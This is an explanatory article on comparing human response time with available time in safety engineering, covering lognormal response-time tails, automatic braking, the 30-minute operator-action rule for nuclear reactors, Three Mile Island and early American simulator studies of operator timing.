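# Human response time and available time: when a machine should act without waiting for a person

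## Comparing the time a person needs with the time there is

In safety engineering, a person's response time runs from the first signal they could notice to their first correct action. Designers compare it with the time available before a hazard causes harm. If there is too little time, they can build a machine that acts without waiting for a person. If there is enough, they can give the job to a person, and regulators then have to accept or reject that choice. The problem arises in nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and automated cars, on time scales from half an hour down to a few seconds or less.

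Two cars are travelling on a motorway at 100 km/h, 50 metres apart. The car in front brakes hard, but the driver behind is looking at a phone and does not. If both cars can brake equally hard, they cover the same distance once they are braking, so the second car must start braking before it has travelled the 50 metres that separated them, which takes 1.8 seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use a similar case to ask whether the car's computer may apply the brakes itself or may only sound a warning. They point out that even a driver who understands the situation perfectly can run out of time.

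### From the fault to the point of no return

In those 1.8 seconds, the driver has to see the brake lights (detection), realise that the car ahead is braking hard and not just slowing (diagnosis), choose between braking and swerving (decision) and move a foot to the pedal (action). The brakes also have to take effect within that time. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, uses nearly the same stages in IDHEAS-ECA, its 2022 method for estimating human error, and adds one for coordination between separate teams.

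How long each stage lasts depends heavily on the job. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right action is always to stop the crane, so diagnosis and decision take almost no time. Operators in a reactor control room may face dozens of alarms at once, which is part of why the same guide expects reactors to need no human action for about the first 30 minutes.

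The guide also sets the response out on a timeline, and the scheme works just as well outside reactors. Here it is with invented figures:

| Seconds after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The fault occurs |
| 2 | The first signal that a person could notice |
| 9 | The point of no return, the last moment at which action can still prevent the harm |
| 12 | The harm occurs, if nobody has acted |

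The sensors take up the first two seconds, and the equipment needs the last three to work once someone has started it. Training the person cannot shorten either period. The time available is the 7 seconds from the first signal to the point of no return.

*Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes how a reactor designer checks whether operators have enough time to act. The designer starts with the time by which the safety function must be complete, then subtracts the delays in the equipment and the physical process and the wait for the first alarm. The remainder is the time available. The time required is the time in which a chosen share of people can detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and complete the action. If the time available is shorter than the time required, the designer should automate the action. If it is longer, the difference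 is the time margin. A separate quantity, the time budget, is the time that a design or a rule actually gives the person before harm occurs or the machine acts, and a designer can set it well or badly.

Analysts can make two errors in this comparison. The NRC's definition of time required includes the time the plant takes to reach the wanted condition, which can be much longer than the time it takes to turn a switch. An analyst who also subtracts this delay from the time available counts it twice. The second error is to compare measured response times directly with the time available. Response time, as Krois and Haas define it, ends at the first correct action, while time required runs until the action is complete, so this comparison underestimates how long people need.

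### Why an average is not enough

Even if people respond in 2.5 seconds on average, some may need more than the 7 seconds available, because response times are skewed to the right. Nobody can respond in much less than the typical time, but a few people take several times as long. *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014) reports that virtually every study of reaction times has found this skew. The NRC describes the same pattern in control-room crews, where most take close to the median time and a small number need far longer, for reasons that go beyond differences in training.

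The designer needs to know the probability that a response takes longer than the time available. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for the time required, whether a mean or a maximum, can hide the risk from variation between crews and conditions.

A common choice of curve is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. It has two parameters, the median $m$ and the standard deviation of the logarithm, $\sigma$. The share of people who take longer than $t$ is

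$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. As an illustration only, with no particular task in mind, let the median be 2.5 seconds and $\sigma$ be 0.5. Then about 8% of people are too late if the time available is 5 seconds, 2% if it is 7 seconds and 0.3% if it is 10 seconds. The mean is 2.8 seconds, which gives no hint of any of this. Nor does adding the standard deviation rescue the average: a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts about one response in a million beyond 10 seconds, whereas the lognormal puts one in 360 there.

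So "time required" is undefined until someone picks a percentile. In the illustration, 95% of people respond within 5.7 seconds, which leaves a margin of 1.3 seconds when 7 are available. Covering 99% of people takes 8.0 seconds, which makes the margin minus one second. The choice of percentile therefore decides whether the basic rule favors a person or a machine, even though the people and the hazard are the same. The percentile ought to depend on how bad the harm is and how often the hazard arises. If the hazard arises a thousand times a year across all the machines in service, about 20 responses a year will be late with 7 seconds available, and about 3 with 10 seconds.

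The result is also very sensitive to $\sigma$, which designers know less well than the median. *InSight-R* (2025), a method for finding likely failures by control-room operators, assumes a value of 0.28. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, finds that the lognormal generally fits operators' times better than other curves do, but reports a 95th percentile as high as six times the median, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.09. Both figures describe control-room work, much of it lasting minutes, so at most the ratios carry over to shorter tasks. Applied to the same median of 2.5 seconds, they give very different shares of people too late:

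| $\sigma$ | 5 s available | 7 s available | 10 s available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.7% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1.09 | 26% | 17% | 10% |

The slow tail matters most here, but it is the part that experiments measure worst. *Distribution of Human Response Times* (2013) notes that most of its trials timed out after 4 or 5 seconds, which can distort the tail. Analysts also trim slow responses. *Using the rejection sampling for finding tests* (2025), for example, removes everything over 3 seconds before fitting a shifted lognormal to one participant's quick responses. The lognormal may also be the wrong curve. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes the ex-Gaussian, which adds an exponentially distributed delay to a normally distributed one, as a better fit to response times. Curves that nearly match in the middle can differ in the tail, so the 0.3%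 in the illustration is much less reliable than the 8%.

The time available varies as well. A fault can develop faster on one day than on another. The NRC's method therefore compares two distributions, and gives the probability of being too late as

$$P_t = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - F_{\text{req}}(t)\right) f_{\text{avail}}(t)\, dt$$

Here $F_{\text{req}}(t)$ is the share of people who have finished by time $t$, and $f_{\text{avail}}(t)$ is the probability density of the time available. The formula weights the share of people who would miss each possible deadline by how likely that deadline is. If the 7 seconds in the illustration is the median time available instead of a fixed value, with its own $\sigma$ of 0.3, the share of people who are too late rises from 2% to just under 4%. Analysts who use a single value for the time available will underestimate the risk, as the NRC acknowledges.

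### Fast and wrong

So far the only way to fail has been to do the right thing too late. People also do the wrong thing in good time. A driver can swerve into an occupied lane within half a second. The NRC keeps the two apart, with $P_t$ for too little time and $P_c$ for errors of detection, understanding, decision or action that occur even when the time is sufficient. It combines them as

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

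Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of responses are wrong however long people have. With 7 seconds available, the total failure rate is 6.9%, and with 10 seconds it is 5.3%. More time cannot bring it below 5%. Past a certain point, the designer gains more from a clearer alarm or a simpler procedure than from extra seconds. ONR's guide for its inspectors likewise states that available time is never the only influence on how people perform, and may not be the main one.

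The fixed 5% is a simplification. ONR's guide assumes that errors are most likely just after an event begins, when people face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening, and the NRC counts time pressure as one of the causes of wrong responses. A very short time budget can therefore increase wrong responses as well as late ones. A longer one gives people a chance to notice a mistake and undo it, if some cue reveals it early enough. However, Krois and Haas report no apparent relationship between error rates and response times in simulator experiments with reactor operators. This is evidence against treating speed as a measure of competence, but it doesn't show that time pressure is harmless, because the experiments did not compare the same task under short and long deadlines.

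The data also mix the two kinds of failure. Chang notes that the recorded times include crews who started with the wrong procedure and later found the right one. Some of the longest times therefore come from crews recovering from an error, and a faster alarm would do little to help them.

### When the machine is wrong

A machine will not necessarily do better. Inagaki and Sheridan's computer has to determine whether the traffic situation is unsafe and whether the driver is already responding, and it can get either wrong. Automatic braking still prevents more accidents than a warning does, because a warning works only if the driver responds in time. But mistaken braking is more dangerous than a mistaken warning, since a car that brakes on a clear road may be hit from behind.

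The designer can reduce mistaken interventions by letting the computer collect more data before it judges. If the system only warns the driver, that wait leaves the driver less time to respond. An advantage of automatic braking is that it can wait longer, because it doesn't have to leave time for a person to react.

Even a low error rate can produce many unwanted interventions, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a system assesses a million situations, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 95 of the 100 and misjudges one safe situation in a thousand, it will make 95 justified interventions and about 1,000 unjustified ones. Some unjustified interventions come from faults, such as a broken sensor. Others, called nuisance activations, happen when the system is working as designed but the person did not need or want it to intervene.

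A shortage of time is therefore a reason to automate only if the machine's misses and false activations do less harm than the person's late and wrong responses. Researchers have used probabilities to make this comparison for engine failure during take-off.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) objects to this whole approach, arguing that automation must defer to people because they remain responsible for the outcome even while the machine is in control. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Inagaki and Sheridan reply, in effect, that final human authority is right only in some situations, since people have limits and it makes little sense to hold them responsible for a decision they had no time to make. The 737 MAX is a strong argument for letting people override a machine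 that has gone wrong, but a weaker one for making the machine wait. An override also takes time to use, so a person who had no time to act may have no time to override either.

### Automatic takeover and driver takeover

Some designs fall between waiting for approval and acting alone. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation. At the sixth step, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. Inagaki uses "trading of control" for any arrangement in which responsibility for a function passes between person and machine, in either direction. Engineers use "takeover" for both directions.

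In an automatic takeover, such as emergency braking, a machine starts a protective action or takes control without waiting for a person. In a driver takeover, a person resumes control from an automated car, usually after a signal from the car called a takeover request. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (2021) covers one such case, in which the automation's performance declines and the driver has to correct it or take control at once.

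Automatic takeovers exist because people respond slowly, whereas a driver takeover depends on the driver responding quickly enough. That driver is also less ready to respond than the one in the motorway example, who was already supposed to be driving. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns in its design standard for automation that reducing people's active involvement may lengthen their response times in an emergency. Response times measured on people who are already in control may therefore underestimate how long someone needs after half an hour as a passenger.

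## Reactors: no operator action needed for the first 30 minutes

Some reactor faults need a response within seconds. Control rods drop into the core to stop the chain reaction, and WENRA (2021), the association of Western European nuclear regulators, expects every reactor to have a system that can do this in 4 to 6 seconds. Nobody proposes leaving this shutdown to a person, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so the plant needs cooling for days, and operators can be very useful during that time. Regulators usually let designers count on operators only after the first 30 minutes.

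The rule applies to the calculation in which designers must show that the plant can survive each design basis event, a fault it must be designed to withstand without exceeding set limits. Unless they can justify an exception, designers may not count on any help from operators in the first half hour, so the safety systems have to cope alone until then. These are the pumps, valves, tanks and electronics that bring the plant to a safe state after a fault, and they are separate from the equipment that runs it normally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, makes the same division in *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), relying on safety systems alone in the short term and adding operators' actions in the long term.

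### When the clock starts

WENRA, the IAEA and the British regulator, ONR, all use 30 minutes, but they count it from different moments and differ in how strictly they apply it.

| Body | What it asks of the designer | When the 30 minutes start |
|---|---|---|
| WENRA | Automatic or passive safety functions, and a justification for any earlier operator action | At the initiating event |
| ONR | Automatic safety systems for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes | When the control room shows operators that the plant needs a safety system |
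| IAEA | A cautious waiting time, for example 30 minutes in the control room or 60 out in the plant | Not stated |

ONR's documents differ slightly on when the 30 minutes starts. Its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge nuclear sites, count from the start of the safety system's initiation. Its guide on early initiation, which interprets those principles, counts from the indication to the operator. ONR notes that in many events the fault and the indication occur at about the same time, in which case the choice hardly matters.

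The starting point of the 30 minutes matters when a fault stays hidden. Suppose a pipe starts to leak and the first alarm sounds 20 minutes later. Under WENRA's wording, the design could rely on operators 30 minutes after the leak began, which gives them 10 minutes from the alarm. Under the British guide they get the full 30 minutes from the alarm, so the plant has to stay safe without their help for 50 minutes. The British starting point, which is also when the time available begins, protects operators better because they can't start to diagnose a fault until they have some sign of it.

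WENRA allows a design to depend on operator action within the first 30 minutes only if the designer justifies it and supports it with clear written procedures. Crews must practise those procedures regularly in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of the control room. The IAEA's wording is looser. It gives 30 minutes as an example and asks designers to justify and validate the time for their own reactor, although ONR's guide describes the figure as a minimum the IAEA requires. The IAEA's higher-level design requirements, which ONR quotes, give no figure in their paragraphs on operator action. They call for automatic action where a fault needs a prompt response, and permit manual action where the time available is "sufficiently long".

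ONR uses the British principles to guide its inspectors' decisions, and they are not design standards either. The law requires a nuclear site's operator to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. A site's operator can therefore depart from the 30 minutes with a good enough argument, though ONR strongly expects new plants to meet it.

### The seven points of the British timeline

ONR's guide explains in the most detail how to apply the rule. It marks seven points between the fault and a safe state. The times in the right-hand column are invented.

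| Point | Meaning | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $T_0$ | The plant needs a safety system to operate | 0 |
| $T_1$ | The control room shows this to the operators | 1 |
| $T_p$ | The operators have detected and diagnosed the problem and are ready to act | 13 |
| $T_2$ | The analysis may begin to count manual action | 31 |
| $T_c$ | The operators have completed the action | 37 |
| $T_3$ | The last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe | 45 |
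| $T_4$ | The plant is in a safe, stable state | 60 |

The interval from $T_1$ to $T_3$ is the time available, and $T_3$ is the point of no return. The guide's rule for $T_2$, with all times in minutes, amounts to

$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30,\; T_p)$$

If the action itself takes a time $d$, then $T_c = T_2 + d$, and the design passes only if $T_c$ comes before $T_3$.

In the example, the crew is ready to act after 12 minutes of diagnosis and planning. The analyst must still assume that they wait another 18 minutes, until minute 31, and then take 6 minutes to act. They finish at minute 37, 8 minutes before the deadline. ONR treats both the 18-minute wait and the final 8 minutes as margins. The wait shows how much caution the rule adds for this fault, and the inspector must judge whether that is enough to cover errors in the estimates.

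Now suppose diagnosis and planning take 40 minutes. Then $T_p$ and $T_2$ both fall at minute 41, the crew finishes at minute 47, and the design fails, even though it gave the crew more than 30 minutes. The rule sets only a minimum, so a designer who meets it still has to work out how long the job takes. If instead the deadline fell at minute 25, the design would fail however quick the crew was. The designer would have to automate the action or make the fault develop more slowly.

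Engineers calculate $T_3$ and the delay before the alarm from the physics of the fault and the performance of the equipment. $T_p$ is harder to estimate because it depends on people. ONR asks for a cautious estimate that allows for the shock of a sudden event. The estimate should include time to finish or drop the current task, work through the alarms and make sense of the situation. Analysts should also check for cliff edges, where a small extra delay would make the outcome abruptly worse.

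The 30-minute period applies only once per event. If new information arrives later, the designer still has to show that operators have time to respond, but the guide does not restart the period. This keeps the rule workable, since a long accident could otherwise restart it repeatedly. One weakness is that no fixed minimum covers a second failure at minute 50, which may surprise a crew as much as the first did.

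### Actions out in the plant

The IAEA gives 60 minutes as an example of the minimum time to allow for actions that need a person to walk to a valve or a switchboard. ONR has not adopted this figure in its principles. It accepts 60 minutes as an assumption early in a design, but warns that this may turn out to be too short even on a realistic estimate.

When the control room directs an action, ONR wants at least 30 minutes allowed for detection and diagnosis there, before the analyst adds time for other steps. Suppose the control room then takes 5 minutes to brief a field operator, who needs 15 minutes to reach a valve and 15 to open it. The total is 65 minutes. Smoke, steam or radiation on the route would add more, and ONR tells inspectors to take such conditions into account.

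A field operator may also notice a fault and deal with it without instructions. ONR generally expects the same 30 minutes for diagnosis, because the operator faces the same initial stress and need to work out what has happened. But it accepts that this can be far too cautious, as with a crane driver who only has to stop the crane. The driver has little to decide, gets a clear signal, has no competing demands, has the controls at hand and can see at once whether stopping has worked. A licensee (the company that holds the site licence) can use features like these to argue for a shorter time, but it still has to show that the driver can do the job reliably.

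ONR also accepts that the 30 minutes may have little value at simpler plants, where only a limited range of faults can occur. At a chemical plant on a nuclear site, for instance, workers may protect themselves by making the process safe and leaving. The analysis then has to support the time claimed for evacuation, which may be well under half an hour.

### Other analyses, other times

The 30-minute assumption applies only to design basis analysis, the cautious check against design basis events. Probabilistic analysis, which estimates how likely various accidents are, uses realistic times, and ONR does not require it to assume half an hour for diagnosis. An operator's action at minute 12 may therefore count in a plant's probabilistic analysis, with some chance of failure, even though the plant's design basis analysis ignores it. The two analyses are consistent because design basis analysis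 tests whether the plant can manage without operators, not what they will probably do.

Severe accidents, which go beyond the design basis, also fall outside the rule. The IAEA permits realistic assumptions about operators in these accidents, and ONR takes a similar approach. But ONR wants inspectors to treat claims of early action with considerable caution, since operators know severe accidents only from exercises and from simulators with limited models. The result is slightly odd, because the fixed minimum disappears in the accidents people are least prepared for, and only the inspector's scepticism replaces it. The minimum doesn't apply because designers size the safety systems for the design basis, and an accident beyond it may require whatever operators can do.

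Some older plants rely on operators to act within the first 30 minutes and may be hard to rebuild, so ONR judges them case by case. The licensee has to explain why it is not reasonably practicable to automate the action, and then show that people can do it in time, even when they have other tasks. ONR expects an obvious alarm, a simple action, feedback that it has worked and regular training. It wants the training to concentrate on the decision, because the action may be rare, have serious safety consequences and cost the company money, and an operator could lose time hesitating to shut down a profitable plant.

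### Is the number arbitrary?

The choice of 30 minutes, rather than 20 or 45, is open to question. ONR concedes that the figure is "not based on a systematic analysis" of how long operators need. Its principles cite international good practice for it, but WENRA gives no measurements alongside its rule, and the IAEA gives the number only as an example. Agreement between these texts does not supply the missing evidence, because regulators may have copied the figure from each other and could all be wrong.

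ONR replies that no analysis could produce a single figure, because the time people need depends on the event, the plant's design, how its owner runs it and what help the operators get. The purpose of the 30 minutes is therefore to make designers provide safety systems large enough to work without early operator action. For example, a tank might supply emergency cooling water at 10 cubic metres a minute from the start of the fault and eventually need refilling by operators. With the invented times above, a designer who relied on the crew as soon as they were ready would expect the refill at minute 19 and could build a tank of 190 cubic metres. Under the rule, the refill comes at minute 37, so the tank must hold at least 370 cubic metres.

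A designer chooses the size of that tank long before there is a control room in which to time a crew. At that stage, ONR considers it reasonable to start from a cautious assumption about how long the crew will take to respond, supported where possible by experience of similar systems. Analysts can later test the assumption with task analysis and simulation, and the designer may have to change the plant if the assumption was not cautious enough.

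The other purpose is to keep safety from depending on people in the first minutes, when ONR assumes they are most likely to make mistakes. That assumption is plausible, but deriving 30 minutes from it would require knowing how quickly the risk of error falls, which ONR does not show. American engineers, whose rule of thumb was ten minutes, did try to base their times on simulator measurements.

So the reply gives a reason for using a round number, but not for choosing 30 minutes. This does limited harm, because the number does not decide the extreme cases. When diagnosis takes longer than half an hour, the longer time applies, and when a task is as simple as stopping a crane, the licensee can argue for less. The rule makes the most difference in between, where a crew would probably be ready in 10 or 20 minutes. There it protects against slow crews and optimistic estimates, but requires larger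 tanks and more automation.

### What operators may do in the meantime

ONR still lets operators act at any time during the first 30 minutes to add protection. They can start a safety system by hand if they see the need before the automatic signal arrives. If a safety system fails to start or performs badly, they can try to restore it or find another way to bring the plant to a safe state. They may also act for commercial reasons, provided that this can't undo the work of a correctly functioning safety system.

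Operators should be able to start a safety system if it has not started automatically, but they should not be able to disable or turn down one that is working while the protection signal is still active. ONR wants the design to prevent them from doing so, rather than relying on them to follow an instruction under stress.

Operators need to be able to tell whether a safety system has failed. ONR therefore asks for a clear and direct display of whether plant conditions have required the system, whether it has operated correctly and whether conditions have gone beyond what it can handle. The ban on operator intervention also relies on the protection signal, which comes from sensors and logic that can be wrong. If a false signal keeps a pump running, operators who are locked out cannot stop it.

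WENRA gives operators more room to intervene than ONR does. For normal operation and the milder faults expected in a plant's lifetime, the design has to "minimize the likelihood" that operators defeat the protection system, but it need not make this impossible. In design basis accidents, the protection system must not prevent operators from taking correct actions if these are necessary. Neither regulator can write a rule that separates correct actions from mistaken ones in advance. ONR therefore relies on the protection system's signal, while WENRA asks designers to keep low both the risk that operators defeat the system and the risk that it blocks a correct action.

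### Three Mile Island

The best-known case of operators overriding a correct automatic action is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open and water escaped. The emergency pumps started automatically and forced water in at high pressure, but the operators cut the flow back within about five minutes of the start of the accident.

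According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the operators reduced the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared that the pressurizer would fill completely with water. The pressurizer is a tank, partly filled with steam, that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and the operators had learned to keep its water at a specified level. The NRC adds that no instrument showed the water level over the core. The staff took a high level in the pressurizer as proof that water covered the core, and they did not know that the relief valve was open. The water in the reactor vessel fell and the core overheated.

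The Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut back the emergency flow. The safety system had responded correctly, and the plant needed no quick human action to save the core. This strongly supports preventing people from turning down a safety system that is working correctly.

The accident is much weaker evidence for the 30 minutes. The operators responded promptly but wrongly, because they misunderstood the state of the plant. Their mistake persisted after the first rush. The emergency flow was off or too low for extended periods that day, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve that could stop the leak. If the design had only kept the operators away from the pumps for the first half hour, they might have cut the flow at minute 31 for the same reason. A reading of the water level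 over the core, or a clear sign that the valve was open, would probably have helped them more than a longer wait.

Three Mile Island is also only one memorable case. Crews who spot a failed pump early and start another prevent the kind of event that leads to a presidential commission, so the accident can't show whether early intervention does more harm than good on average. It supports ONR's distinction between adding protection and removing it, which leaves those crews free to start the second pump.

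### New texts and passive cooling

The European figure has not changed recently. WENRA's *Status of Implementation of 2020 SRLs in National Regulatory Frameworks* (2026) tracks how far national regulators had adopted the 2020 requirements by 1 January 2026. Those requirements include the 30-minute figure. In Britain, ONR reissued its guide in November 2024 in a new template, with its references checked, and plans its next review for 2029.

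ONR (2026) opened a consultation in July 2026 on a complete rewrite of the British principles behind the guide, and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. The rewrite is much shorter, states expectations in more general terms and separates them from detailed guidance. ONR's summary of the changes mentions none to the 30-minute rule, but such a rewrite could move a specific number of minutes into guidance. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* still calls for an analysis of human reliability wherever people's actions affect safety.

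Changes in reactor design may affect the rule's practical importance more than changes in its wording. WENRA's requirement already accepts "passive means" as an alternative to automation. A passive cooling system relies on gravity, evaporation or the natural circulation of warm water, so it needs no pumps, though valves may still have to open to start it. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself passively for 72 hours after a design basis accident without any operator action, compared with the half hour that regulators ask for.

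With three days available, nearly any crew can finish a diagnosis, call in specialists and correct a first mistake. The designer provides this time by slowing the accident down rather than making people or machines respond faster. In its draft for nuclear chemical processes, ONR also prefers reactions that change slowly compared with the response time of the equipment. But somebody could also close the wrong valve during those three days, so a working safety system still needs protection from its operators even when cooling is passive.

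## Reactors: the American attempt to base the rule on measured times

American reactor designers in the 1970s often followed an unwritten "ten-minute rule", under which a design could not rely on operators to take any action that safety required in the first ten minutes after a fault. In *Safety Related Operator Action*, a preliminary study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Bott and Haas found no stated basis for the rule and noted that designers frequently used other times. Designers and regulators therefore had to argue over the assumptions for each plant separately.

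In 1973 the American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body that writes industry standards, began work on a standard to replace these arguments. Its first draft kept the ten minutes and applied them to all accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against the draft in April 1974 because it wanted more automation and much longer waits, such as an hour. The chairman of the writing group then did most of the rewriting, and in November 1976 the society released a version for trial use as N660. The draft was controversial because a strict rule could force changes to future plants and perhaps to existing ones.

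The writing group admitted that no available data could justify the specific times in the 1976 draft. It published them anyway, because designers needed something consistent to work from, and listed research that might supply better figures. By the time of Bott and Haas's study, the group planned to keep the framework and fill in the times once it had measurements.

N660 covered only "required" actions, those the safety systems depended on to keep the plant within its limits during a design basis event. Bott and Haas found very few of these in the safety reports of typical plants, so they widened their search to actions the operating procedures called for. The draft set no criteria for extra helpful steps operators might take, and it ignored harmful ones. Bott and Haas explain that this kept the problem tractable. But it also left out the kind of failure that occurred at Three Mile Island.

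### A minimum wait, then 45 seconds per switch

A design that relied on operators had to pass two tests. One set a minimum wait after the alarm, during which the analysis could not count on any operator action. (The draft called this wait a time margin, which is a narrower use of the term than the usual one.) The wait gave operators time to get over the initial shock, diagnose the fault, plan a response and check that the automatic systems had worked. Its length depended on the class of event:

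| Class of event | Minimum wait in the 1976 draft | Minimum wait in the 1981 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate frequency (Condition II), the mildest | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Infrequent (Condition III) | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Limiting fault (Condition IV), the rarest and most severe | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The other test covered the action itself. The 1981 draft allowed at least 45 seconds for each manipulation, which meant operating a control once and checking a light or meter to confirm that the equipment had responded. If operators had to return later for a separate set of manipulations, the draft added a fixed allowance for noticing the new signal and planning. For the mildest class, this allowance was one minute.

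Suppose a severe fault would take the plant past a design limit after 30 minutes. The alarm sounds at minute 1, the minimum wait is 20 minutes, and the equipment needs 3 minutes to take effect. If the task takes $n$ manipulations, the design passes when

$$1 + 20 + 0.75n + 3 \le 30$$

Four manipulations take 3 minutes, so the plant is safe at minute 27 and the design passes. Ten take 7.5 minutes, so the plant is not safe until minute 31.5 and the design fails. At most eight would fit. A designer with a ten-step task would have to automate it, simplify it or make the fault develop more slowly.

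The class of event affects the required time far more here than the task does. Going from four manipulations to ten adds 4.5 minutes. Moving the same fault into the mildest class of the 1981 draft would shorten the wait by 15 minutes, and the ten-step task would then be complete and effective at minute 16.5. The required time therefore depended heavily on the assumption that people need longer to respond to severe events. According to the draft, they need longer because severe events are more frightening and because they are rarer, so operators know them less well.

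### Twenty-four teams and ten malfunctions

Bott and Haas had proposed timing operators in training simulators, then checking the results against records from working plants. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, reported the results for boiling-water reactors, in which the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. They timed 24 teams, mostly of four people, from three electricity companies during a week of refresher training in a replica control room. The researchers mixed ten malfunctions in with the other exercises without telling anyone which was coming. A computer checked the position of every switch four times a second.

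The researchers measured response time from the first signal of trouble to the first significant action by anyone in the team. An action counted as significant if it came from the written procedures, or followed from them, and was specific enough to show that the team had begun to assess the fault. For eight malfunctions the first signal was an alarm. For the other two, a failed feedwater controller and a loss of condenser vacuum, the researchers measured from the start of the fault, because the instruments showed it before any alarm sounded.

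The typical times below are geometric means, which equal the median if times follow a lognormal curve, as these roughly did.

| Malfunction | Class | Typical time (s) | 95th percentile (s) | Minimum wait in the 1981 draft (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel damage | Limiting fault | 6.9 | 22 | 1,200 |
| Loss of off-site power | Infrequent | 12.2 | 55 | 600 |
| Relief valve stuck open | Infrequent | 88.6 | 350 | 600 |
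| Loss of shutdown cooling | Moderate frequency | 6.9 | 57 | 300 |
| Feedwater pump trip | Moderate frequency | 10.1 | 55 | 300 |
| Feedwater controller failure | Moderate frequency | 11.9 | 69 | 300 |
| Turbine trip | Moderate frequency | 16.7 | 54 | 300 |
| Condenser tube leak | Moderate frequency | 74.7 | 322 | 300 |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | Moderate frequency | 112 | 297 | 300 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Moderate frequency | 185 | 387 | 300 |

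(The 55 seconds for loss of off-site power is probably a misprint. The slowest team took 32 seconds, and the published upper percentiles are identical to those for the feedwater pump trip.)

Response time did not follow severity. The most severe event drew one of the two fastest responses, and the three slowest responses in the mildest class each took at least six times as long as the typical response to a loss of off-site power. Statistically, the malfunctions fell into a quick group of six and a slow group of four, and the quick group included malfunctions from all three classes. Krois and Haas, who reviewed these results and similar experiments on 34 crews at pressurized-water reactors, also found no apparent link between response time and severity.

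Beare and colleagues attributed the differences to how clear the signal was and how much checking the response needed. When a relief valve sticks open, an operator has to leave the main panels and read a temperature recorder at the back to identify the valve. When a condenser leaks, the operator has to compare several instruments to work out which condenser it is. Fuel damage sets off an unmistakable radiation alarm and shuts the reactor down automatically, and operators know the first steps after a shutdown by heart. The 6.9 seconds therefore mainly reflects the speed of a drilled response to a shutdown, and is poor evidence of how long a crew needs to understand what has happened to the fuel.

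The 185 seconds for condenser vacuum also needs careful interpretation, because it includes time before anyone noticed the fault. The main early sign was a slow fall on a digital power meter. But even without this case, the measured times don't support the draft's classes. The condenser leak and the radioactive cooling water are also in the mildest class, and the researchers timed both from an alarm.

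The writing group had recommended basing its times on the 95th percentile. By that standard, the 1981 wait of five minutes was slightly too short for two of the mild malfunctions and only three seconds longer than needed for a third. The twenty-minute wait was too long for fuel damage, at more than 50 times what 95% of teams needed to start responding.

### Does severity still deserve a longer wait?

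These results are weaker evidence against the draft than they look. Only three of the ten malfunctions came from the two more serious classes. More importantly, a simulator cannot make operators fear for their lives or for the public, and Beare and colleagues accept that their data provide no evidence on whether stress slows people down.

They had a better argument against the other reason, rarity. How well operators know an event depends more on training than on how often it happens. Every operator had practised for a large pipe break, although none had seen one in a working plant. Operators may therefore recognise a rare fault covered in every training course more easily than a common one that instructors skip.

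Covering a larger share of crews when the harm is greater, say 99.9% instead of 95%, would justify only about one minute of the 20-minute wait for fuel damage, according to a lognormal curve fitted to the published figures. Extrapolating that far from two dozen teams is shaky, but the estimate would have to be 20 times too low to justify the whole wait. Stress, the work of diagnosis after the first action, or caution would have to justify the rest.

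The spread between teams is just as much a problem for a fixed rule. The 95th percentile was about twice the typical time for loss of condenser vacuum and eight times the typical time for loss of shutdown cooling. The lognormal curve's $\sigma$ ranged from about 0.45 to 1.27, so even the lowest value was above the 0.28 that *InSight-R* assumes for control-room work. Designers need to predict response times for new tasks, but Beare and colleagues concluded that this would be hard because response time depends so heavily on the task.

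### Missed steps

The researchers also counted the steps that teams left out, including only switch operations that the procedures named and required without conditions. Teams missed 33 of 614, or 5.4%, whereas a handbook of the time suggested a general rate of roughly 0.3% for skipping an item in a procedure.

The rate varied by company. Operators whose own control room the simulator copied missed 3.1%, and those from a second company missed 10.4%. Unfamiliar controls may explain part of this gap, but the three teams from a third company, whose plant also had a different layout, missed nothing in 74 opportunities.

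The overall figure could be too high or too low as a measure of dangerous error. Many of the missed steps were minor housekeeping, and skipping one step that involved four switches counted as four errors. But the count excluded wrong actions, and omissions where the procedures gave operators a choice.

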